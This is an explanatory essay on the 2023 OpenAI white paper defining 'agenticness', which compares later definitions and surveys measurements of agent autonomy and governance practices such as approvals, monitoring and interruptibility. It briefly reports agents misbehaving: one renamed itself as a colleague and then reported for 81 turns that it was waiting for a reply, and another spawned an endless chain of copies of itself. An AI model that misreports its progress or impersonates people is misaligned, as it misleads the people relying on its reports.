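# "Agenticness" in OpenAI's 2023 Paper on Governing Agentic AI

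## The 2023 definition and its four components

In AI governance, agenticness is the degree to which an AI system can achieve difficult goals in complicated surroundings without close human supervision. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed the term in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, as a way to discuss AI "agents" without first settling which systems count as agents.

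The white paper's opening example is a user who asks a personal assistant for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening. A highly agentic assistant would work out the ingredients, find sellers, buy what the user needed and have everything delivered with a printed recipe. A model that only answers questions could supply the recipe, but the user would still have to do the shopping. Most of the paper concerns the precautions that developers, deployers and users of such assistants should take, and the definition identifies the systems those precautions apply to.

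### Why the question came up in 2023

A language model by itself produces text. By 2023 developers were wrapping these models in software that turned some of the text into actions, such as a web search, and fed the results back to the model so it could choose the next step. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk that OpenAI posted in April 2024, Shavit (2024) said that this wave of language-model agents had inspired the focus on agentic AI. His favourite example was an agent with the goal of optimising its own code. It reasoned that it should create a new agent for the job and gave that agent the same prompt, which started an endless chain of agents, each handing the work to the next. Shavit took this as a sign that the systems then were not very good at being agentic, though he saw progress every month.

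OpenAI was by then selling products that pointed the same way. On 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference, it released GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with instructions, extra knowledge and a choice of skills. Developers could connect a GPT to a database, an email inbox or a shop. Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, a newsletter report from the event, describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI employee had a GPT scan her calendar for clashes and then send a message about one of them in Slack. The same day brought the Assistants API, an interface through which outside developers could give a model instructions, documents and tools, including a place to run code. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) presented it as the company's first step towards helping developers build "agent-like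 experiences". (The product has since gone: according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut it down on 26 August 2026 and moved developers to its Responses API.)

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Platformer that clear, direct actions were acceptable for the time being but that anything involving high-level planning was not. In *Introducing GPTs* (2023), OpenAI predicted that GPTs would eventually take on real tasks in the real world, noted that people in the field often discuss such systems as "agents", and promised more analysis of the societal implications soon. The white paper followed about five weeks later, along with a call for research proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023). The call opened on 14 December, offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000, and named GPTs and the Assistants API as examples of the trend toward agentic systems.

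### An earlier list of four

The idea that agency comes in degrees was already in print. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had set it out at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in June of that year, and the OpenAI authors cite them as the literature they follow in speaking of "agentic" systems. Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate harms before companies deployed more agentic systems. They also wanted to counter the view that the developers of an algorithm fully control what it does. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all define agency differently, so they did not try to define it as something a system either has or lacks. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

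- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

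They illustrate the idea with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens and reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the searching and compiling itself. WebGPT, a language model with access to a web browser, could already do this to some extent. The user saves a good deal of work but loses the chance to specify which papers are relevant.

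### The four components

Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". (The transcript of the talk has "adaptively" instead of "adaptably".) They break agenticness into four components and illustrate each with a pair of systems, one of which has more of it.

*Goal complexity* covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. The goal can include a required level of reliability, speed or safety. In the paper's example, a system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a text classifier that can only sort the same questions into "law" and "programming".

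*Environmental complexity* is how complex the settings are in which the system can succeed. A setting is more complex if, for instance, it spans several domains, involves several stakeholders, or requires operating over a long time or using several external tools. A program that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess, because it can win wherever the chess program can and in many other settings.

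*Adaptability* is how well a system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. The paper's example is customer service, where a human representative can handle unforeseen requests that an automated service following fixed rules cannot. This is the only one of the four examples in which a human ranks higher.

*Independent execution* is the extent to which a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. The authors compare an ordinary car with a "level 3" self-driving car, which can drive itself in only some conditions. Shavit explained to his audience that the driver of an ordinary car has to hold the wheel and work the pedal constantly, while a level 3 car may require neither in specific situations. He also called limited supervision the most important part of the definition.

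*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives no scale for any of the four components and no rule for adding them up, so its definition is much better suited to comparing systems than to scoring a single system.

The 2023 definition keeps some of the older list. Directness of impact is almost unchanged, but is now called independent execution. Long-term planning is reduced to operation over long time horizons, one of the things that can make an environment complex. Goal-directedness becomes an assumption. Shavit and colleagues suppose that an agentic system can be modeled as having goals, including the goal of following someone else's instructions, and ask how hard and how varied those goals are. Underspecification has no component of its own, though adaptability partly overlaps with it.

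The larger change is an emphasis on success. Chan and colleagues mainly describe how a system operates and what its makers trained it to do, while the OpenAI components concern what a system can achieve. The agent that kept creating copies of itself had a goal, had not been told how to reach it, and acted without a human in between, all of which would count to some degree on the earlier list. Shavit nevertheless offered it as an example of a system that is bad at being agentic, because it never got anything done.

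Researchers still use the earlier list too. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems and their safety disclosures, follows Chan and colleagues in loosely defining what counts as an agentic system.

### A property with no cut-off

The AI agents of popular culture, such as Samantha in the film *Her* and HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are helpers that can take on arbitrary tasks. Shavit and colleagues thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was surprisingly knowledgeable and clever in some ways but could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They could not find a clear point between GPT-4 and these fictional helpers at which a system becomes an agent.

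Developers were making AI systems more agentic by adding to existing models. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* notes that "chain-of-thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps with strategic reasoning, while code execution helps with independent execution and web browsing helps with adaptability. The same GPT-4 could therefore have more or less agenticness depending on the software around it, and none of these additions clearly makes it an agent. Shavit asked his audience whether GPT-4 is an agent, and whether it becomes one inside the kind of software he had just shown them. He answered that no binary notion exists and that "it's kind of a continuum".

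The paper generally uses "agentic AI systems" for systems with high degrees of agenticness, without specifying how high, because "agentic" describes a property that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, while "agent" names a class that a system either belongs to or does not. It still uses "agents" in places because that is the prevailing term. In the talk, Shavit called "agenticness" "kind of a mouthful" and said that his listeners could also think of it as agency, the word that a lot of lawyers prefer.

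Because agenticness is a continuum, concern about governing a system can also rise by degrees. Shavit expected the problems he described to grow in proportion to how agentic a system is, with no threshold below which they vanish. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that people define agents and agency differently for different purposes, and says that many or all of its practices would apply under many of those definitions.

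### What agenticness leaves out

Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from several ideas that people associate with agents in everyday talk. A system can be highly agentic without being conscious, having its own motives, or being a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally). The authors generally picture agentic systems as pursuing goals that humans define, in environments that humans determine, often alongside human teammates.

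A system can be agentic without looking or behaving like a human. A human-like appearance or manner can still make people more likely to perceive it as agentic, which the authors think matters for responsible design. A system doesn't need a physical body either, and the authors consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots. When independent execution has physical consequences, as in a driverless car, it can raise both the risks and the opportunities.

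Finally, agenticness is conceptually distinct from how well a system performs a given task and from how general its capabilities are, but the authors say that improving either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in some contexts. For instance, a model may become good enough at writing code that someone is willing to let it run the code unattended.

Chan and colleagues had also set consciousness aside, and they distinguished agency from autonomy. Many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without a human operator, but they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making. In Chan and colleagues' account, such robots have autonomy but no agency, and calling a system agentic does not shift any moral responsibility from people to the system.

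### Other wordings in circulation

The sentence containing "adaptably" is the white paper's formal definition, but its section on definitions begins with a different description. There, agentic systems are characterised as able to take actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time", without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. This description gives more prominence to underspecification and the long time horizon than the four components do. It describes a kind of system rather than degrees of agenticness.

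Later writers have drawn on different versions of the definition. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) starts with something close to the second description, autonomous action towards a specified goal without pre-defined behavioural scripts. It then lists the four components, with "autonomy" in place of independent execution. Schneider's survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) quotes the white paper's abstract, which describes agentic systems as those that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". That version omits adaptability and the environment, and uses "pursue" where the full definition uses "achieve". Schneider takes this to mean that an agent may choose its own problems to solve. The body of the white paper suggests otherwise, because it describes the systems it covers as ones whose goals come from humans.

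*The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) recounts that a nonprofit advocacy group borrowed the wording of OpenAI's full definition in 2024 and called the property "agenticity". The group paired it with "agentiality", the degree to which a system has actual authority to represent its user. Public-policy writers have cited the pair.

### The case for wanting more of it

Shavit and colleagues argue that a more agentic version of a given system will in many cases be more beneficial, provided that its makers design it safely and the people involved follow appropriate practices. A model that can browse the web and revise its searches based on what it finds may answer far more accurately, particularly about events after its training. A coding assistant that writes a program, runs it, assesses the results and corrects its own mistakes saves the user from directing each step. An assistant that asks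 for clarification at the right moment may also serve people better than an app with a great many settings.

Agenticness also lets one person do more. In the paper's radiology example, a tool that only classifies images may make a radiologist slightly more efficient. A tool that could also compile the report and ask patients basic follow-up questions without human supervision might free enough time for the radiologist to see many more patients.

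"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also describes agenticness more broadly as an "impact multiplier" for AI as a whole. Much of what people expect from AI depends on systems that can act. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If AI needs agenticness to spread into so many activities, greater agenticness will probably make its effects more frequent and more pronounced, and bring them sooner. According to the paper, AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology, comparable to the steam engine or electricity, even without significant further advances in agenticness. With such advances, the economic gains may be larger, and the paper mentions a "post-work" society as a more speculative possibility.

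A multiplier increases harms as well as benefits. Shavit and colleagues note that steam and electricity greatly raised living standards over time but also did significant harm to many who lived through the change, especially people in less powerful groups. OpenAI warned in its call for grant proposals that agentic systems could amplify existing harms, such as bias and unequal access, and add new risks, including loss of human control. Shavit and colleagues do not claim that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse.

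## Other views of what makes a system an agent

Most later writers agree with Shavit and colleagues that agency comes in degrees, but they differ on what to measure. Some require a system to pass a test before they assess its degree of agency. Others look for agency in the software around the model, or in the organisation that uses it.

### Adding impact to the scale

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of AI agents, including the one in the OpenAI white paper, and identified four properties, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its scale is adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single simple goal to breaking a hard goal into many subgoals and balancing them against one another. Generality is the range of tasks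 a system can do, from one task to every cognitive task that humans perform. Efficacy, which has no direct counterpart among OpenAI's four components, is the power to affect surroundings that matter to people. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions, even if both pick trades equally well.

The efficacy level comes from a matrix of two factors. The first is the system's power over its environment, which can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The second is the type of environment, which can be simulated, mediated (the system affects the outside world only through people) or physical. Constrained power in a simulated environment scores 1, and each step up in either factor adds a point, so comprehensive power over a physical environment scores 5. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment.

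Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then drew up profiles of four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles show why a regulator might treat a Waymo car more strictly than a chatbot that can do far more kinds of work. The matrix fits software agents awkwardly, though, because an agent that deletes a company's database is neither working through people nor moving physical objects. The authors call the matrix initial guidance and suggest that it might also need to include speed, scale and reversibility.

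### A minimum before the degrees

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, objects that researchers use "agent" for very different systems. For example, in one paper from an AI conference, the "agents" are language models in a hierarchy that makes medical decisions, while in another from the same conference they are systems that learn by trial and error to play games such as hide-and-seek. Benchmarks for "agents" have the same problem, because their designers test whatever they consider an agent to be.

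Bent therefore sets three minimum requirements:

- Environmental impact: the system's actions change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe or measure.
- Goal-directed behaviour: it pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps.
- State awareness: it keeps and updates some representation of its environment from one interaction to the next.

She grades the systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistency over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Simple chatbots fail the test, but a robot vacuum cleaner passes, with a grade of intermediate for temporal coherence and autonomy and threshold for the other three dimensions. A language model with tools may pass or fail, depending on how its developers built it.

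A test like this stops a vendor from calling every chatbot slightly agentic. But the system has to alter its environment "meaningfully", and judging what is meaningful is much like judging where a system falls on a scale. Bent's examples also don't fully match the test. She excludes static expert systems, which give predefined responses, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not one of her three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner passes even though she says it cannot improve with experience.

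### A model in a loop

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that placing systems on a sliding scale is a mistake. They hold that a language model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools. The software prompts the model for text, reads that text as a command, executes the command on an outside system, feeds the result back to the model and repeats until some condition ends the loop. A chatbot that only answers lacks this loop, so in their view removing human supervision doesn't make it an agent. They call the idea of "levels of autonomy" a fallacy, and they find it in the EU's AI Act and in guidance from the US standards body NIST.

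They argue that agency is separate from the power of the model. In their best example, a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database is highly agentic. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a loop exists and which tools it can call than to judge how adaptable a system is.

"Highly agentic" still describes a degree. One system that runs in a loop may only search the web while another can alter bank records, so the loop alone doesn't distinguish them. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition includes the phrase "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. Their argument supports a structural threshold for agency, but systems past that threshold still differ in how agentic they are.

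### Agency in the organisation

*Lost in Definition*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats agency as relational, arising from how an organisation combines technology, people and rules. Identical software can therefore have more agency in one office than in another. The brief imagines a military organisation that deploys what the vendor calls a simple planning assistant. The organisation later discovers that the tool has changed its planning cycle, reduced debate about what to do, and left people unsure who is responsible for flawed decisions. Testing the software alone would probably reveal none of these effects.

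CSIS proposes classifying systems by where they sit in a workflow, what they may start without approval, and how they work with people or other agents. It also asks who is responsible when a system acts, how earlier design and workflow choices shape its output, and which human routines it disrupts. Nobody can answer most of these questions by examining a product alone, and the answers vary by customer. CSIS accepts this drawback and keeps technical benchmarks as a baseline.

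### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

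Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the model, the tools and the user's request the same across levels. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which areas to explore further.

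This distinction shows an ambiguity in OpenAI's term "independent execution", the extent to which a system *can* reliably achieve its goals with limited supervision. Suppose a developer makes a very capable agent ask permission before every step. The agent's independent execution is high if the term refers to the model's ability, but low if it refers to the product as built.

### Performance and generality by other names

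Shavit and colleagues say agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on a given task and from generality. Yet goal complexity includes "how wide of a range of goals" the system could achieve, which sounds much like generality. The program that plays every board game has more environmental complexity than the chess program because it can play more games. Independent execution depends on how "reliably" a system reaches its goals, and reliability is a kind of performance.

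"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" can be defended for separating task performance from agenticness, because two concepts can be distinct even when one contributes to the other. An image classifier may be almost perfect at its task and still depend on a person to give it a picture and act on the answer. I find no equally good defence for separating generality from agenticness.

Under OpenAI's definition, a system would become more agentic if its range of goals grew, even if nothing else changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's approach is clearer on this point because they list generality explicitly.

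### Adding up the components

The example below scores three systems from 1 to 5 on the four components to show what happens when someone tries to combine them. The scores are illustrative, not measured. The chess engine pursues one very hard goal under fixed rules and needs no help during a game. The customer-service agent handles refunds and complaints and passes unusual cases to staff. The coding agent does varied programming work with many tools, and its user occasionally steps in.

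| System | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Customer-service agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The coding agent scores at least as high as the customer-service agent on every component, so it never ranks lower, whatever the weights. The chess engine's rank depends on the weights. If all four components count equally, it comes last with an average of 2.5, behind customer service (2.75) and coding (3.75). If independent execution counts for 60% and the other three share the rest equally, the chess engine comes first with about 3.7, ahead of coding (3.4) and customer service (2.9). Both sets of weights are consistent with the white paper.

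Much of the white paper's argument does not need a total score for agenticness, because it compares more and less agentic versions of the same system. Giving a chatbot a web browser, for example, may raise several components and lower none. When the systems are different products, however, there is often no answer to which is more agentic. Even in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, three of the six possible pairs, including Claude and Waymo, have no system that is more agentic overall. Someone comparing such systems has to say which component matters for their purpose.

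### Measuring goal complexity by task length

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured in human effort. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of this kind. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

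The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

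The figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that were eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

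The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can make it slightly harder or much harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

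The success rate also matters, especially for a definition that requires reliability. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR's time horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

Task length also measures only the difficulty of goals and gives little information about their range. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

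### Measuring independence in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring independent execution. It draws on millions of interactions between users and the company's models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work.

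New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, "limited direct supervision" can mean a different kind of supervision, not necessarily less of it.

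Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product. This is closer to the views of CSIS and of Feng and colleagues than to the idea of scoring a system on its own. It also means Anthropic's minutes and METR's hours are not comparable. METR measures the difficulty of tasks in tests with no human interaction, while Anthropic measures elapsed time in sessions where Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt.

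### How much damage a system can do

None of OpenAI's four components covers the consequences of a mistake, and data from Anthropic suggest that this is a gap. Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Automated checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for users scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. An organisation that set its precautions by autonomy alone would therefore take more precautions with the system checks than with the medical records, although the ratings are rough and some of the calls may have been simulations.

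A defender of the 2023 definition can answer that agenticness describes what a system can achieve, while the damage it does depends on where people deploy it. A highly capable agent in a sealed test environment may be harmless, and a single score for ability and danger would hide that. Shavit and colleagues do note that physical consequences can raise the risks. The defender's argument is a good reason to keep ability and danger separate, but agenticness alone then can't determine how much precaution a system needs. That also requires something like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale.

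### Writing a rule without a cut-off

A law has to establish whom it covers, which a continuum does not do. A company selling a booking assistant, for example, needs to know whether a duty applies to it. Bent's three requirements and Osmond and Jego's loop are both attempts at a yes-or-no answer.

One reply is that the rule can set the cut-off instead of the definition. A rule could require approval for every payment above a certain sum, however agentic the system that makes it. It could also set different requirements for different levels of a single scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for systems with restricted autonomy, while highly autonomous ones may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. Osmond and Jego warn, however, that if regulators reserve "agentic AI" for Levels 4 and 5 of an autonomy scale, they exempt Level 3 agents that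 already have the loop and the tools.

Shavit and colleagues can also reply that, as they remark, many or all of their practices apply under many alternative definitions. A legislature could adopt the practices but use Bent's test or the loop to decide which systems they cover. That protects the practices from most of the objections to the paper's definition, but it also means that the definition has little effect on where they apply.

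### How the word has shifted

Later writers often use "agentic" to name a class of systems, which the white paper had tried to avoid. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, reserves "Agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several sub-agents, as distinct from simple "AI agents". Osmond and Jego object that a single model in a loop can be highly agentic without any sub-agents.

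"Agenticness" has acquired a second meaning. Bent uses it for the degree to which a system has characteristics commonly associated with agents, including learning and temporal coherence, whereas OpenAI's definition depends on achieving goals. "Agentiality", which Whitt paired with "agenticity" in the 2024 advocacy paper and called "a measure of relationship", is closer to CSIS's concerns. For example, a shopping assistant could be very good at buying things but have no authority to buy them for anyone in particular.

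Companies also disagree about what an agent is. CSIS compared how leading firms describe agents and found that autonomy was the only one of seven features they all required, and that they disagreed about what counts as autonomous. McKinsey's description appears to include customer-service chatbots as rudimentary agents. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers found no clear line between agents and GPT-4, but the company now explicitly excludes chatbots from its definition.

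## What the paper asks of developers, deployers and users

Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to introduce the problem that most of their paper addresses. A user tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented the purchase, so it is unclear who should be held responsible.

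The company that developed the model could have made it better at following users' goals. The company that built the assistant could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to give purchasing authority to a system with a reputation for mistakes. Even the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. (In his 2024 talk, Shavit told the story with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket, and left out the airline.)

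Each of the four can therefore blame the other three. Shavit told his audience that when everybody could have acted differently, perhaps nobody in particular feels responsible, so nobody has an incentive to fix the problem. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

### Agreeing on the precautions first

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that society agree on "baseline best practices" for each party. After a harm, people can then ask whose failure to follow those practices allowed it to happen. Suppose the baseline required user approval for every non-refundable purchase. If the assistant's maker left out the approval step, the maker is at fault. If the assistant showed the destination and price and the user approved the purchase without looking, the user is more at fault.

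Shavit and colleagues want at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to reduce harm efficiently. A human entity can be a person, a corporation or another legal entity, but not an AI system alone. They also mention more radical schemes, such as making agents legal persons and requiring them to carry insurance, which they see as attempts to solve the same incentive problem.

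Legislators could write a baseline into regulation, insurers could make it a condition of cover, and courts could consult it when deciding what reasonable care requires, though it would not itself be law. Shavit also expected some market pressure, because careless agents annoy their users. He imagined something like "a Yelp for agents", where users could warn each other.

If everyone followed the baseline and the assistant still bought the ticket, the test would identify no one to hold accountable, but the principle still requires someone to be. The paper does not settle who that would be, and says it has no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

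### The three parties

Shavit and colleagues divide the work among three roles and illustrate them with a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's Assistants API. The *model developer* builds the AI model that powers the agent. In this example, the developer is OpenAI and the model is GPT-4.

The *system deployer* builds and runs the system around the model, including its instructions, tools and interface. Two companies share this role in the example. OpenAI serves the model and connects it to tools, while an application developer designs the interface, writes the standing instructions and supplies an email template for invitations. The *user* is the customer who starts a session and gives the assistant its scheduling requirements.

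If the application developer further trained GPT-4 on its own data, it might also share the role of model developer. The authors leave open how companies that share a role should split its duties. They also mention the compute provider, which runs the chips, and third parties that deal with the agent, such as the airline.

The paper proposes seven practices. It often names several parties for one practice, and the talk was more definite about who should take the lead:

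| Practice | Shavit and colleagues, 2023 paper | Shavit, 2024 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability for the task | Deployer or user; developer and deployer also test for potential harm | Deployer or user |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | Deployer sets up approvals and user gives them; any of the three may set limits | Mainly deployer |
| Setting default behaviours | Mainly developer, with deployer | Mainly developer, with deployer |
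| Making activity legible | Deployer | Deployer |
| Automatic monitoring | Deployer or user | Preferably deployer; user also possible |
| Attributability | No party named | Probably deployer |
| Interruptibility | Deployer, with duties for developer, user and compute provider | All three parties, with compute provider as last resort |

The deployer has a part in every practice in the talk and in all but one in the paper. That makes the unanswered question about shared roles more serious, because two companies may each assume the other has set up the approvals or the monitoring.

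### Testing the agent before relying on it

Before anyone relies on an agent, the deployer or the user should check that it does the intended job reliably in the conditions it will face. Shavit suggested that users try it on a few examples whose answers they already know. Developers and deployers should also test how much harm the agent could enable, by accident or through misuse.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that methods for testing agents barely existed in 2023. It describes an early deployer using GPT-4 to build a troubleshooting agent for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The deployer split the work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and tested each separately. But an agent that passes all three tests may still fail to chain the steps together, and real use brings rare situations nobody thought to test. Similar difficulties slowed the arrival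 of self-driving cars. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, and they leave open how much testing is enough.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that tests of separate steps could easily miss. An agent in a simulated software company could operate the chat program well, but when it had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

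Published tests of whole agents are still uncommon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of 30 prominent agents. The index relied mostly on public information, so other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

### How small errors add up

Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors can compound over a long sequence of actions and make failure likely. The simplest version of this argument assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, or *p*^*N*:

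| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time is more likely to fail than succeed at a task of 69 or more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model with per-step accuracy *p* can complete a task of roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with an overall success rate of *s*. A small improvement in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, therefore makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

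Real agents break these assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, so their errors were not independent. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

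Agents can also notice and fix mistakes, which the simple formula rules out. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much this matters with a model in which an agent has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, that rises to about 60%.

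Researchers disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord abandoned that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

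Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If the hourly chance were 50% on every task, it would complete only 25% of the two-hour tasks. The risk of failure therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk, but they depended on assumptions that could not be verified from the data. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

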